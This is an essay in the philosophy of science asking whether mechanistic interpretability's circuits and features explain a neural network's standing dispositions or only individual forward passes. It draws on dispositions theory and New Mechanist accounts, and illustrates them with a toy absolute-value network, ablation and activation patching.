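# Can circuits and features explain what a neural network is disposed to do, or only how it processed one input?

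## What are dispositions, processing episodes and constitutive explanations?

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that aims to explain what neural networks do by finding the working parts inside them. A neural network is a large calculation, and during training a computer adjusts the numbers in it over many examples until the results improve. No programmer specifies how the network should finish a sentence or sort a photograph, so even its makers usually cannot say how it does so. Researchers call the parts they look for features and circuits, and a typical result has the form "this circuit explains the behaviour".

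A network's "behaviour" can mean its output on one input or its general tendency to respond in a certain way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) opens with a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, continuing "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have", even though a plural noun stands right next to the verb. Someone who explains this by pointing to a circuit may mean that the circuit produced "has" in this one run. Or they may mean that it accounts for the model's standing tendency to match verbs to their subjects, including in sentences nobody has typed yet. Evidence for the narrow claim need not support the broad one, because the circuit that produced the verb in this sentence could play no part in the next.

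In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe both questions in the field's history. Some researchers studying large networks asked why a model had made "this particular decision". Mechanistic interpretability developed around the question of how a model solves a "general class of problems". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues count being able to predict a network's behavior from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs, as one way of understanding it. But experiments that run a network can only test it on inputs that someone has chosen.

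Philosophers call a standing tendency a disposition, and they call an explanation of something by its parts a constitutive explanation. Both terms have standard definitions with known problems.

### Weights, activations and circuits

A network small enough to check by hand makes the technical vocabulary easier. It takes in one number, x, and has two internal units, h1 and h2:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(−x)

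output = h1 + h2

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When x is positive, h1 equals x and h2 is zero. When x is negative, h1 is zero and h2 equals -x. Their sum is therefore always the absolute value of x.

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies the values passing along its connections. This network has four weights. The connection from x to h1 has a weight of 1, the connection from x to h2 has a weight of −1, and the connections from h1 and h2 to the output each have a weight of 1. In a real network, training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it runs, and they change with the input. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and a processing episode is a forward pass that happens at a particular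 time on a particular input. In the episode at x = 3, h1 is 3, h2 is 0, and the output is 3. With the same weights, an episode at x = −5 gives an h1 of 0, an h2 of 5, and an output of 5.

Language models work on the same principle with far more weights. Most are transformers, which break a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these lists. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feedforward blocks transform the list at each position. Finally, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. After "A report about the Impressionists", it gives "has" a higher probability than "have".

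Individual neurons in networks of this size are often poor units to study because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, they tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Researchers therefore look for directions as well. The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, and a direction gives each entry a weight, so that the weighted entries add up to a single number. A feature is a unit or direction that researchers take to stand for some property of the input or output, such as the subject of the sentence being singular. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out some task. For verb agreement, a proposed circuit might include a few attention heads that carry the subject's number forward to the place where the verb is due, and a later block that raises the score of singular verbs.

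Researchers test such a proposal by interfering with the network and watching the output, because reading a property off the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare reading off a property to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples. This could be done with good enough instruments, but it wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

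Ablating a part means removing or neutralising it, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Ablating h1 during the run at x = 3 drops the output from 3 to 0. Ablating h2 in that run changes nothing, because h2 is already zero, but the same ablation at x = −5 drops the output from 5 to 0. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the value that the same part had in another run. Copying h1 from a run at x = 7 into the run at x = 3 changes the output to 7. A patch can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Copying h2 from the run at x = −5 into the run at x = 3 makes both units positive at once and gives an output of 8. In a language model, a researcher might run "A report about the Impressionists" and "Some reports about the Impressionists", copy one activation from the plural run into the singular run, and see whether probability shifts from "has"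 to "have".

### What a disposition is

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, illustrates the standard picture with a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and striking is the circumstance in which the manifestation occurs, which other philosophers call the stimulus or triggering condition. The causal basis of the glass's fragility consists of the properties causally responsible for the shattering, which are properties of its molecules and their bonds. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson proposed a stricter definition in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) takes as its starting point. They define the basis as the property that, together with the triggering condition, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, where chance is involved, for the manifestation to have the chance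 it has.

An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. A fragile glass, for example, may never break. This has made dispositions look odd to philosophers, because two objects can always behave the same way and still differ in what they *would* do. A language model stored on a disk has no activations when nobody is running it, but if it were run, it would favour "has" after "A report about the Impressionists".

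The standard picture applies fairly directly to that model. The triggering condition is a text that has a singular subject and breaks off just before the verb, whatever other nouns come between the two. The manifestation is a higher probability for the singular verb than for the plural one. The basis is the weights together with the arrangement of operations that use them, since the same numbers in a different arrangement would compute something else. The choice of manifestation matters a little because the text and the weights fully determine the probabilities, but a product built on the model may pick the next word at random according to those probabilities. The disposition to *print* "has" is then a matter of chance, unlike the disposition to favour it.

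Conditions around a glass can keep it from breaking when struck even though it is fragile, or make it break even though it isn't. This is a problem for analyses that equate a disposition with a single conditional, such as that a glass is fragile just in case it would break if something struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed an analysis of this kind.

C. B. Martin's example is a dead electrical wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The conditional "the wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it" is therefore true, even though the dead wire lacks the disposition to conduct. David Lewis responded by adding the disposition's causal basis to the analysis. On his version, an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would combine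 with the trigger to cause the manifestation, provided the object kept that property for long enough after the trigger. The dead wire has no such property. A network could have a fink too, such as a script that swaps in different weights whenever a certain kind of prompt arrives.

Masking is harder to deal with. Most people would say that the fragile glass is still fragile when it is in a box with plenty of packing material, even though it would not break if something struck it. The glass keeps the basis of its fragility throughout, so Lewis's clause about keeping the basis does not help. The packing blocks the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the break.

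An ablation may mask a network's disposition or remove the basis of that disposition. Setting an activation to zero for a single run, without changing the weights, is roughly like packing a fragile glass, which protects it from breaking but leaves it fragile. Deleting the weights changes the network itself, and so may remove the basis. Linguists draw a related distinction between competence, what a speaker is able to do, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model's high test score may not reflect the ability that the test was meant to measure, and that an error does not always show that the ability is missing.

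Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. According to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, it has a more specific disposition, to break when struck *in the absence of packing*, and Lewis leaned the same way in his treatment of masks. The distinction matters more for language models than for glass, because much of what could mask a model's response arrives in the same input as the trigger. If the instruction "use plural verbs throughout" comes before the sentence about the Impressionists, the model may well continue with "have". Perhaps the instruction masked a disposition to match verbs to subjects, or perhaps the model only ever had a disposition to match them when the text contains no contrary instruction. Either description is defensible, but they cover different classes of input, so anyone who claims that a circuit explains the disposition should say which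 class they mean.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman drop the single conditional. On their account, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which the triggering condition holds. A glass that would survive a blow in a padded box still counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the other situations in which it is struck. The account also allows for degrees, which suits a model that gets agreement right in most sentences and wrong in a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a good way of comparing proportions across infinite sets of situations. If a language model has a limit on the length of its input, the set of possible inputs is finite, so that problem does not arise. But almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, so counting them all equally would reveal very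 little about how the model handles English, and any other way of weighting the inputs needs a defence.

A single disposition can have many triggers and many kinds of manifestation. A fragile thing can be struck, twisted or shaken, and it may shatter, crack or splinter. Philosophers call such dispositions "multi-track", and most of them accept that some exist, though E. J. Lowe did not. Electric charge is perhaps the clearest case, since the same charge disposes an electron to undergo different forces at different distances from another charge. Verb agreement in a language model also looks multi-track, since it can appear as "has", "is" or "hangs", depending on the sentence. The absolute-value network is multi-track in the same way as charge. It is disposed to return the absolute value of any number it receives, which covers 3 for 3, 5 for −5 and infinitely many other pairs, but any one episode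 displays only one of these pairs.

The same disposition can also have different bases. Doubling the weight from x into h1 and halving the weight from h1 to the output changes the network's weights but not its output for any x. In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski takes such possibilities as a reason not to identify a capacity with its basis, since the same capacity would then have to be identical with two different structures. One can still say that a particular glass is fragile because of its particular molecular structure. D. M. Armstrong did identify dispositions with their bases, but added that the identity is contingent and that some other property might have played the same role. This disagreement matters little for the study of networks, since on either view a network's weights cannot be determined from its disposition alone.

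### Mechanisms, and two directions of explanation

The idea of explaining a thing by taking it apart is ancient, but the version that best fits interpretability comes from the New Mechanists, a group of philosophers of biology and neuroscience. They were reacting against the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature, which biologists rarely do. Biologists usually describe how things work instead. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are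 the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. The organisation includes the entities' positions and shapes, and the order and rate of the activities. If the cells were too far apart, for example, the same molecules would diffuse without effect.

Most New Mechanists now accept a less demanding definition, something like Stuart Glennan's minimal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats as the common core. On this version, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. It drops the requirement of regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. Under both definitions, a mechanism is always a mechanism for something it does, so an explanation cannot describe the mechanism of a worm without specifying an activity, such as crawling,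 feeding or backing away.

Carl Craver, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, later introduced a notation that has become standard. A system S does something, its ψ-ing (ψ is the Greek letter psi), by means of parts, the Xs, that do other things, their φ-ings (φ is phi). In Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, S is the roundworm *C. elegans* and its ψ-ing is backing up when something touches its head. The Xs include touch-sensitive neurons in the head, motor neurons and muscles, and their φ-ings include firing and contracting. Only some of the worm's parts are involved in backing up, and those are constitutively relevant to it. New Mechanists have argued at length over how an experiment can establish that a part is constitutively relevant. On this view, a neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing up and not a cause of it, because causes have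 to be distinct from their effects.

Craver and colleagues also redraw the scheme as a process that runs from an input to an output, with the φ-ings as the steps on the causal path between them. This version fits a network rather well. When the input is 3, the output is 3, and the process in between consists in h1 taking the value 3, h2 taking the value 0, and the output unit adding them.

An explanation of that sort is constitutive. The term comes from Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 distinguished two ways of fitting an event into the causal structure of the world. An etiological explanation gives the causes that came before the event, and a constitutive explanation describes the event's components and how they are organised. For example, the etiological explanation of a balloon's expansion is that somebody heated it. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside were moving with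 more energy on average and hitting the skin harder. The distinction also applies to mental capacities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of memory, where the etiological question is how children come to have the capacity to recall episodes from their past, and the constitutive question is how human beings encode such episodes.

Ylikoski clarifies the distinction with three questions about a single glass: how did it become fragile, what makes it fragile, and why did it break? The first and third questions are causal, and their answers will mention things like how the glass was made and the hammer blow that broke it. The second is constitutive, and its answer describes the glass's current structure. "Why is the glass fragile?" can be a request for either the glass's history or its structure, and answering one request does not answer the other.

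The same questions apply to the absolute-value network. It came to return absolute values because somebody chose four weights by hand or, in a trained network, because training set them. The four weights and the way they connect x, h1, h2 and the output make it a network that returns absolute values. It returned 3 in one run because somebody fed in 3. A further question, with no counterpart on Ylikoski's list, is what steps took the network from input to output in that run. The answer involves the activations 3 and 0, which exist only during the run. Because this answer concerns what happened within the episode rather than before it, it is constitutive by Salmon's test. But it applies to only one run, whereas the answer in terms of weights and connections holds for every x.

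Ylikoski would reserve the word "constitutive" for explanations of capacities. Craver and his co-authors apply it to explanations of things that are going on, and they compare a would-be mechanism whose parts have no activities to a stopped clock. The absolute-value network is in the same condition when it is stored on a disk, because it has its four weights but no activations. It is still disposed to return 3 when given 3. The New Mechanists disagree about whether a mechanism can explain that disposition or only the runs in which the network manifests it.

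## Can a mechanism explain a disposition, or only its manifestation?

Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, argue that a mechanism can explain only the manifestation of a disposition. They begin by pointing out that the New Mechanists write at length about mechanisms but say little about phenomena, the things that mechanisms explain. This matters because a mechanism includes only the parts relevant to its phenomenon. For example, the circuit that explains why a language model wrote "has" in one sentence may have different parts from the circuit that explains its general tendency to match verbs to subjects.

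### What a mechanism could explain

Kaiser and Krickel set three conditions for any account of phenomena. It has to fit the way biologists describe what they explain, such as a muscle fibre contracting, a plant growing towards the light or a rat finding its way through a maze. It has to keep constitutive explanations distinct from etiological ones. It also has to treat the phenomenon as something that a mechanism could constitute, which for them means something with parts in both space and time. The opening of an ion channel, a pore in a nerve cell's membrane, can be part of an electrical pulse travelling along the cell at that moment, but not part of one that travels along it two days later. Much of their argument against dispositions depends on this requirement about time.

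One candidate for the phenomenon is an input together with an output, such as a muscle fibre that is relaxed at one moment and contracted a little later. The mechanism would then operate between the two and cause the contracted state, so the explanation would be causal and the mechanism would not be part of the phenomenon. A looser version uses the input and output only to identify the phenomenon as whatever has those causes and effects. Kaiser and Krickel reply that this leaves out too much, because a neuron could receive its usual stimulus and pass on its usual signal without the characteristic pattern of voltage along its length, which is what neuroscientists want to explain. The looser version also leaves open what sort of thing the phenomenon is. "Returning 3 when given 3" could describe a run of a network or a disposition that the network has even while stored on disk.

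Another candidate is the state in which a mechanism ends. Carl Craver and William Bechtel discuss a general who dies of a heart attack. If his being dead is part of the mechanism, the mechanism lasts as long as he stays dead, which is odd. If his being dead comes after the mechanism, the mechanism caused it and the explanation is etiological.

Kaiser and Krickel also reject bare behaviour, such as contracting or navigating without mention of what contracts or navigates. Behaviour has parts in space only because the object that behaves has them. Naming the mechanism as the thing that behaves doesn't help either, because it is the mouse, not its navigation mechanism, that navigates a maze.

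Kaiser and Krickel propose that a phenomenon is an "object-involving occurrent", meaning an object engaged in something. Occurrents take place or obtain over time, and they include processes, events and states. Examples of object-involving occurrents are a muscle fibre contracting, an ion channel being open and an organism reproducing. Kaiser and Krickel exclude the state of merely having a disposition, both as a phenomenon and as part of a mechanism. They take this exclusion from Machamer, Darden and Craver, who wrote in 2000 that mechanisms "do things". A network returning 3 on a particular occasion fits the proposal well, because the network is an object and the run is a process whose steps all take place during the run.

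### The argument against dispositions

The remaining candidate is a disposition, and Kaiser and Krickel admit that it looks promising. Spatial memory seems to be a capacity. Phototropism, the growth of plants towards light, seems to be a disposition that plants have even in the dark. Their argument against this candidate runs roughly as follows:

1. A mechanism consists of objects and the occurrences in which they take part, and merely having a disposition is not such an occurrence.
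2. A mechanism therefore exists only while something is actually happening.
3. An object can have a disposition while nothing is happening that would manifest it.
4. An explanation of why an object has a disposition cites the object's parts and their dispositions. For example, a glass is fragile because the bonds between its molecules are easy to break. Such an explanation does not describe a mechanism.
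5. An explanation that cites happenings instead, such as the bonds breaking, explains what goes on when the glass breaks, which is the manifestation.
6. Mechanisms can therefore constitutively explain the manifestations of an object's dispositions, but not the dispositions.

The argument still holds if, instead of citing breakable bonds, we say that the glass is fragile because its bonds break *when* something hits it hard enough. Kaiser and Krickel consider a sentence like this and hold that it changes the subject to the breaking of the glass. That doesn't seem quite right, since the sentence is true of a glass sitting safely on a shelf. But for the same reason, it describes what the bonds would do, not something that is happening, so the explanation still cites a disposition of the bonds.

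Another objection is to the claim that dispositions are "merely potential". Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, calls it a fallacy to conclude that a disposition is absent just because its manifestation is. Any French citizen over eighteen is potentially president, which doesn't give them a president's powers but does give them the power to run for the office. By the same reasoning, the glass on the shelf is fragile now, and only its breaking is hypothetical. Kaiser and Krickel could accept this, because their argument requires only that being fragile is not a process, and so has no stages that a mechanism's workings could constitute.

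Kaiser and Krickel also appeal to what biologists do. When biologists describe the mechanism of muscle contraction, they explain the process by which a fibre contracts. When they describe how the body regulates blood flow, they explain how blood pressure returns to normal after, say, someone gets up suddenly from a warm bath. Kaiser and Krickel allow that biologists sometimes explain why things have the dispositions they have, but deny that they do so by giving constitutive mechanistic explanations.

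This is the weaker of their two arguments. The standard account of phototropism describes how a plant detects light, how this changes the movement of a hormone called auxin, and how the shaded side of the stem then grows faster. A botanist could give the same account to someone who asked how plants are *able* to grow towards light. Ylikoski makes a similar point about cognitive neuroscience. In his view, cognitive neuroscientists try to understand how animals of a particular kind can perceive, remember and infer, rather than explain what one animal did on one occasion.

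Kaiser and Krickel deal with this kind of generality by distinguishing types from tokens. A token is a single instance, such as one neuron in Peter's brain firing, and a type is the kind to which it belongs. They treat phenomena primarily as tokens. A generalisation such as "neurons fire when a certain stimulus is present" describes a type, and its validity depends on the existence of the tokens. Krickel went further in her 2018 book *The Mechanical World*. According to Stuart Glennan's review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she is a nominalist about types of mechanism, meaning that she thinks only particular mechanisms exist. Basing generalisations on tokens works well enough for neurons, which have fired many times, but less well for a language model's responses to sentences nobody has given it, because a generalisation restricted to those sentences has no tokens.

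Kaiser and Krickel discuss muscles and mice, not neural networks, but their argument applies to a trained network with little adjustment. While stored on disk, the absolute-value network has no activations that could belong to a mechanism for returning absolute values. Kaiser and Krickel accept the parallel conclusion about a stopped clock, and think that calling one a mechanism is loose talk. The stored network is still disposed to return 5 when given −5. If their argument is sound, no mechanism constitutively explains that disposition.

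Running the network doesn't help much. During a run on the input 3, a mechanism does exist, and it explains how the network returned 3. But the network's disposition to return 5 for −5 is no more manifest than it was when the network was stored on disk. Likewise, a language model in constant use does not manifest its dispositions toward any text it isn't processing at the time.

### Capacities as the thing to explain

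Ylikoski holds almost the opposite view, that constitutive explanation is only for capacities. He objects to the New Mechanists saying that mechanisms explain "behaviour", because the word can refer to either a capacity or its manifestation. On his account, a system S has a capacity k in circumstances T because of its components and their organisation O. In the absolute-value network, k is the capacity to return absolute values, and T includes a computer that runs the program and does the arithmetic correctly. The components are h1, h2 and the output unit, and O is the pattern of weighted connections between them.

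The circumstances are easy to overlook. Ylikoski gives the example of an electric drill left inside a nuclear reactor. The drill can cause a major disaster, but it would be foolish to study this ability by looking inside the drill. Likewise, a network's weights give it no capacities without something that can read them and carry out the operations.

Ylikoski also recommends phrasing explanatory questions as contrasts, such as why the network returns the absolute value of a negative number rather than zero. It does so because the weight from x to h2 is −1 rather than 0. In a network where that weight was 0, h2 would always be zero and the output would be ReLU(x). This answer explains a difference between two dispositions, and it would be just as good if nobody had ever run either network.

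He can give this answer because he uses "constitution" for a different relation. For Kaiser and Krickel, constitution relates happenings to a longer or larger happening that contains them. For Ylikoski, it relates a system's capacities to the capacities and organisation of its parts, and it takes no time. If someone changes the weight from x to h2, the network's capacity changes at the same instant, though any run that reveals the change comes later. The demand that a phenomenon have parts in time makes sense for a run but not for this relation.

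The philosopher Robert Cummins had argued since the 1970s that capacities are the proper target of explanation. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he argued that biologists cite a part's function to explain a capacity of the system that contains it. For example, some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole that expels excess water, which explains how they can live in fresh water without bursting. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* (1983), he argued that explanation by causal laws suits changes of state but not capacities, and that psychologists mainly need to explain capacities.

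Cummins (2000), in *"How Does It Work?" Versus "What Are the Laws?"*, explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. One of his examples is an assembly line, which can produce a complicated product because each station can do a simple task and the product results when the stations do their tasks in the right order. This explanation cites only what the stations can do and how they are arranged, so it holds even when the line isn't running. His other example, a Turing machine, is closer to a network. It is an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions. Cummins points out that someone who has the table can explain everything the machine can do, but may not be able to predict what it will do next without knowing its initial state.

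Different analyses can fit the same capacity. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. A description of their shared capacity to multiply can't settle which method each machine uses. Timing can help, because the second machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, whereas the first machine's time depends roughly on the number of digits. Cummins, however, regards the timing as incidental to the capacity.

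An analysis of this kind need not mention parts. Cummins can multiply 27 by 32 because he can multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on, but as far as anyone knows, these are abilities of the whole man and not of components in his brain. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that such analyses can still be good explanations. However, they are not yet constitutive explanations in the sense that matters for circuits. A researcher might propose that a language model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular and then favours a matching verb. This analysis of the model's capacity could be correct even if no single attention head did any of these things. Cummins insists that an analysis must eventually reach dispositions that the system's make-up can explain, because otherwise there is no reason to think that the system does the task in that way.

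Glennan's early work goes further by putting dispositions inside the mechanism. He took mechanisms to be systems, such as watches, cells and hearts, whose parts have dispositions and interact when those dispositions manifest. On this view, a heart is still a mechanism between beats. Kaiser and Krickel concede in a footnote that mechanisms of this kind "clearly could explain dispositions". They reply that the New Mechanists do not conceive of mechanisms this way, and that they aim to work out what follows from the New Mechanists' conception, so their conclusion depends on that conception.

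It is unclear how many New Mechanists share this conception. Kaiser and Krickel name Glennan as the only one who thinks of mechanisms as objects. But Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, draws on several New Mechanists to describe their models as accounting for a system's capacity to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also describes a constitutive explanation as the decomposition of a capacity. Either New Mechanists have been careless about the difference between a capacity and its exercise, or many of them mean to explain capacities.

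Glennan has moved towards the other side since his early work and, as Kaiser notes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, now speaks of entities and activities too. Kaiser's own position also leaves room for dispositions, as properties of the parts. For example, a muscle cell's internal calcium store has properties that enable it to release calcium when a signal arrives. For Kaiser, the release is a component of the mechanism of contraction, but the unmanifested disposition to release calcium is not. A biologist describing the mechanism in the usual way will probably mention both.

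### Explaining dispositions by more dispositions

Kaiser and Krickel observe that explanations of dispositions cite further dispositions, which raises the worry that such explanations don't explain anything. The glass is fragile because its bonds are breakable, and the bonds are breakable because of something else with its own disposition. Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. A long chain of dispositions might be just as uninformative.

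This is different from a worry that Squires raised in 1968. He argued that since a disposition shows itself only sometimes, an object would need a second disposition to manifest the first, then a third, and so on. As Kistler reports, D. M. Armstrong replied that the series adds nothing to the original disposition. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, but the rain is the only fact involved. But each step in the chain from the glass to its bonds adds something new.

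By Cummins's test, such a step is more informative when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind from it, and when their organisation accounts for much of the difference. "Dormitive virtue" fails because it is just the power to put people to sleep under another name. The explanation of the absolute-value network passes modestly, because neither h1 nor h2 alone can return the absolute value of every number, but they can when an output unit adds their results.

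As for the length of the chain, Ylikoski points out that causal explanations face the same problem. Every cause has a cause, perhaps all the way back to the Big Bang, but people can still explain why a window broke. The facts an explanation cites must be true, but they don't need to have been explained already.

A neural network seems to offer something better, a place where the chain stops. In the absolute-value network, the weight from x to h1 is 1, which is a fact about the network as it is, not about what it would do. The fact that 1 times 3 is 3 is arithmetic, not a disposition. Facts of these two kinds are enough to prove that the output is the absolute value of x for every x, including numbers nobody will ever feed in.

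But the disposition belongs to a physical copy of the network, together with a computer that would run it, because a calculation isn't disposed to do anything. The computer multiplies correctly because its processor is disposed to do so, which in turn depends on how its transistors are disposed to switch. Even the stored weights may also be dispositional, since on a magnetic disk they consist of magnetised regions, and Kistler lists being magnetised among the dispositional properties. He reports that philosophers generally presuppose that dispositions have a "categorical" basis, meaning one that isn't itself dispositional. Whether they are right is a question for metaphysics and physics that can't be answered by examining a network.

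Researchers who want to explain a network's dispositions usually don't need to answer that question. Ylikoski compares two laptops of the same model, one of them much slower than the other. The keyboards are identical, so they can't explain the difference, but the amount of memory might. Similarly, if two networks run on the same processor and only one returns absolute values, the processor is part of the background and the weights or the wiring explain the difference. So an explanation can reasonably stop at the weights if the question is why this network has a disposition that another on the same hardware lacks.

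The weights also raise some doubt about the first step of the argument against dispositions. Kaiser and Krickel allow mechanisms to include states, such as an ion channel being open, as long as the state does not merely consist in having a disposition. A weight's being −1 looks like such a state. The stored weights take up space and keep their values for as long as the network has its disposition, so one could try to say that they form a mechanism for the disposition, even on the disk. Kaiser and Krickel would presumably answer that a mechanism has to be doing something, and the stored weights are not doing anything. Another problem is that the weights account for what the network would do only in combination with the operations that would use them, and appealing to those operations reintroduces the disposition.

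Someone can find the bottom of the chain without understanding the network. Cummins made this point about the trained networks of his day. A programmer can train a network to do a task that the programmer has no idea how to do, and afterwards may still have little idea how the network does it. By his test, multiplying and adding are so much simpler than choosing the right verb that nearly all of the explanation has to come from how those operations are organised. A list of weights contains that organisation but doesn't make it intelligible.

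### Krickel's four kinds of mechanistic explanation

Krickel has since argued that dividing mechanistic explanations into etiological and constitutive ones is too coarse. She distinguishes four kinds by what they explain, and counts only two as constitutive.

| Kind | What it explains | Example | Relation of the mechanism to it | Constitutive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | An event | How a neuron comes to release neurotransmitter | The mechanism causes it | No |
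| Input-output | Outputs in relation to inputs | How the release varies with the signals that the neuron receives | The mechanism causally links the two | No |
| Filler | A process that scientists first identify only by its role | How protein synthesis works | The mechanism is identical to it | Yes |
| Dimensioned | The behaviour of an object that contains the mechanism | How a mouse navigates a maze | The mechanism is a proper part of it | Yes |

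The last two need explaining. "Protein synthesis" can start out as a placeholder name for whatever process begins with the separation of two strands of DNA and ends with new proteins. Once biologists have discovered the steps, protein synthesis just is those steps. In a dimensioned explanation, the object is more than its mechanism. A car's doors are part of the moving car but not of the mechanism that moves it, and a mouse's navigation mechanism may not explain why the mouse tires halfway through a maze. The term "dimensioned" comes from philosophical accounts of how the properties of parts realise those of a whole, where the parts and the whole are different individuals.

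A single finding about verb agreement could serve in any of the four. Suppose researchers find a few attention heads that carry the subject's number to the position of the verb. To explain why the model ranked "has" highest in this run, they can cite the heads as causes. To explain how the preference for "has" changes when the subject becomes plural, they can cite the same heads as a causal link between inputs and outputs. If "agreement" names whatever goes on between subject and verb, they can say that agreement is what these heads do. And if the question is how the whole model continues the sentence, the heads' activity is part of what the model is doing, along with much that has nothing to do with agreement.

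None of the four explains a standing disposition. The input-output kind comes closest, since it can cover a range of inputs, but Krickel classes it as etiological. She also considers the idea that the phenomenon is a causal role, meaning an abstract property that many different mechanisms could have. Abstract properties have no location and no parts in space or time, so she concludes that explanations of them are functional, not mechanistic. A stored network's dispositions are probably causal roles in this sense. If so, Krickel can agree with Cummins that they have an explanation, and disagree only about whether to call it mechanistic.

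### What remains when the word is settled

Much of the dispute is about the word "mechanism". In his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Glennan argues that Krickel makes two senses of the word look like two rival theories. People can call the heart a mechanism because it is a system that pumps, or they can call the heart's pumping a mechanism. In the system sense, a network stored on a disk is a mechanism, and the dispositions of its parts can explain the dispositions of the whole network. Kaiser and Krickel accept this when they concede that dispositional mechanisms could explain dispositions. In the process sense, there is no mechanism until somebody runs the network, and then the mechanism explains only that run. Ylikoski uses the word in a third way, for networks of dependence between facts, which can hold whether or not anything is happening. No discovery about neural networks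 could show that one of these uses is correct.

Even once we settle what the word means, an explanation of a run is not an explanation of a disposition. If we change the weight from h2 to the output in the absolute-value network from 1 to 2, the altered network still computes 3 in h1 and 0 in h2 when given 3, and returns 3. Given −5, however, it returns 10. A complete record of the activations in the run on 3 would fit both networks, although only the original is disposed to return absolute values. Two systems can also share a capacity but go through different steps, as Cummins's two multiplying machines do.

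A disposition and its manifestation can also depend on different parts. In the run on 3, ablating h2 changes nothing. Kaiser requires every component of a mechanism to engage in some activity while the mechanism runs, and it is at best debatable whether a unit that stays at zero does so. But without h2, the network would return zero for every negative number, so an explanation of its disposition to return absolute values has to include h2. In general, explaining a disposition requires saying what the parts would do on other inputs, and the activations from a single run don't supply that information.

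## Are neural networks mechanisms in the New Mechanists' sense?

Philosophers who call neural networks mechanisms usually hope to learn what a network's parts would do on inputs other than the one being studied. Explaining a disposition requires the same knowledge, but few of these philosophers say whether they are trying to explain the disposition itself or the individual runs in which the network displays it.

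### The case from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin by criticising explainable AI (XAI), the wider field that builds tools for explaining the outputs of AI systems. XAI researchers match a tool to a particular user and situation. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a classification to show which features of the input mattered most. Other tools tell people what they would have had to change in their data to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook think these tools do their jobs, but that even a large collection of their outputs would not show how a system works as a whole. For that, they argue, researchers need to find the functional organisation that elicits "behavioural patterns and dispositions", so that they can anticipate how the system might respond to new inputs.

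One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and Kästner and Crook say that this made the behaviour easy to explain and predict. The finding explains how a written word could count as evidence of a phone, but not quite why the word outweighed the apple. Explaining that would require knowing how strongly the neurons respond to each and what later parts of the network do with the responses.

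Kästner and Crook propose studying neural networks as biologists study organisms, using three strategies that New Mechanists have described. Decomposition breaks what a system does into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition builds the system back up from what researchers have learned. The parts they have in mind are often working units that form during training, such as circuits, rather than the neurons and layers that programmers specify. The activities of these units are the functions they come to perform, such as detecting a curve.

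Curve detection is also their main example. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated an image to excite each neuron in the first five layers as much as possible, then sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. Starting from neurons that seemed to detect curves, they followed the weights back towards the input. Simple edge filters fed into rough line detectors, which fed into detectors for lines and early curves, which fed into the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

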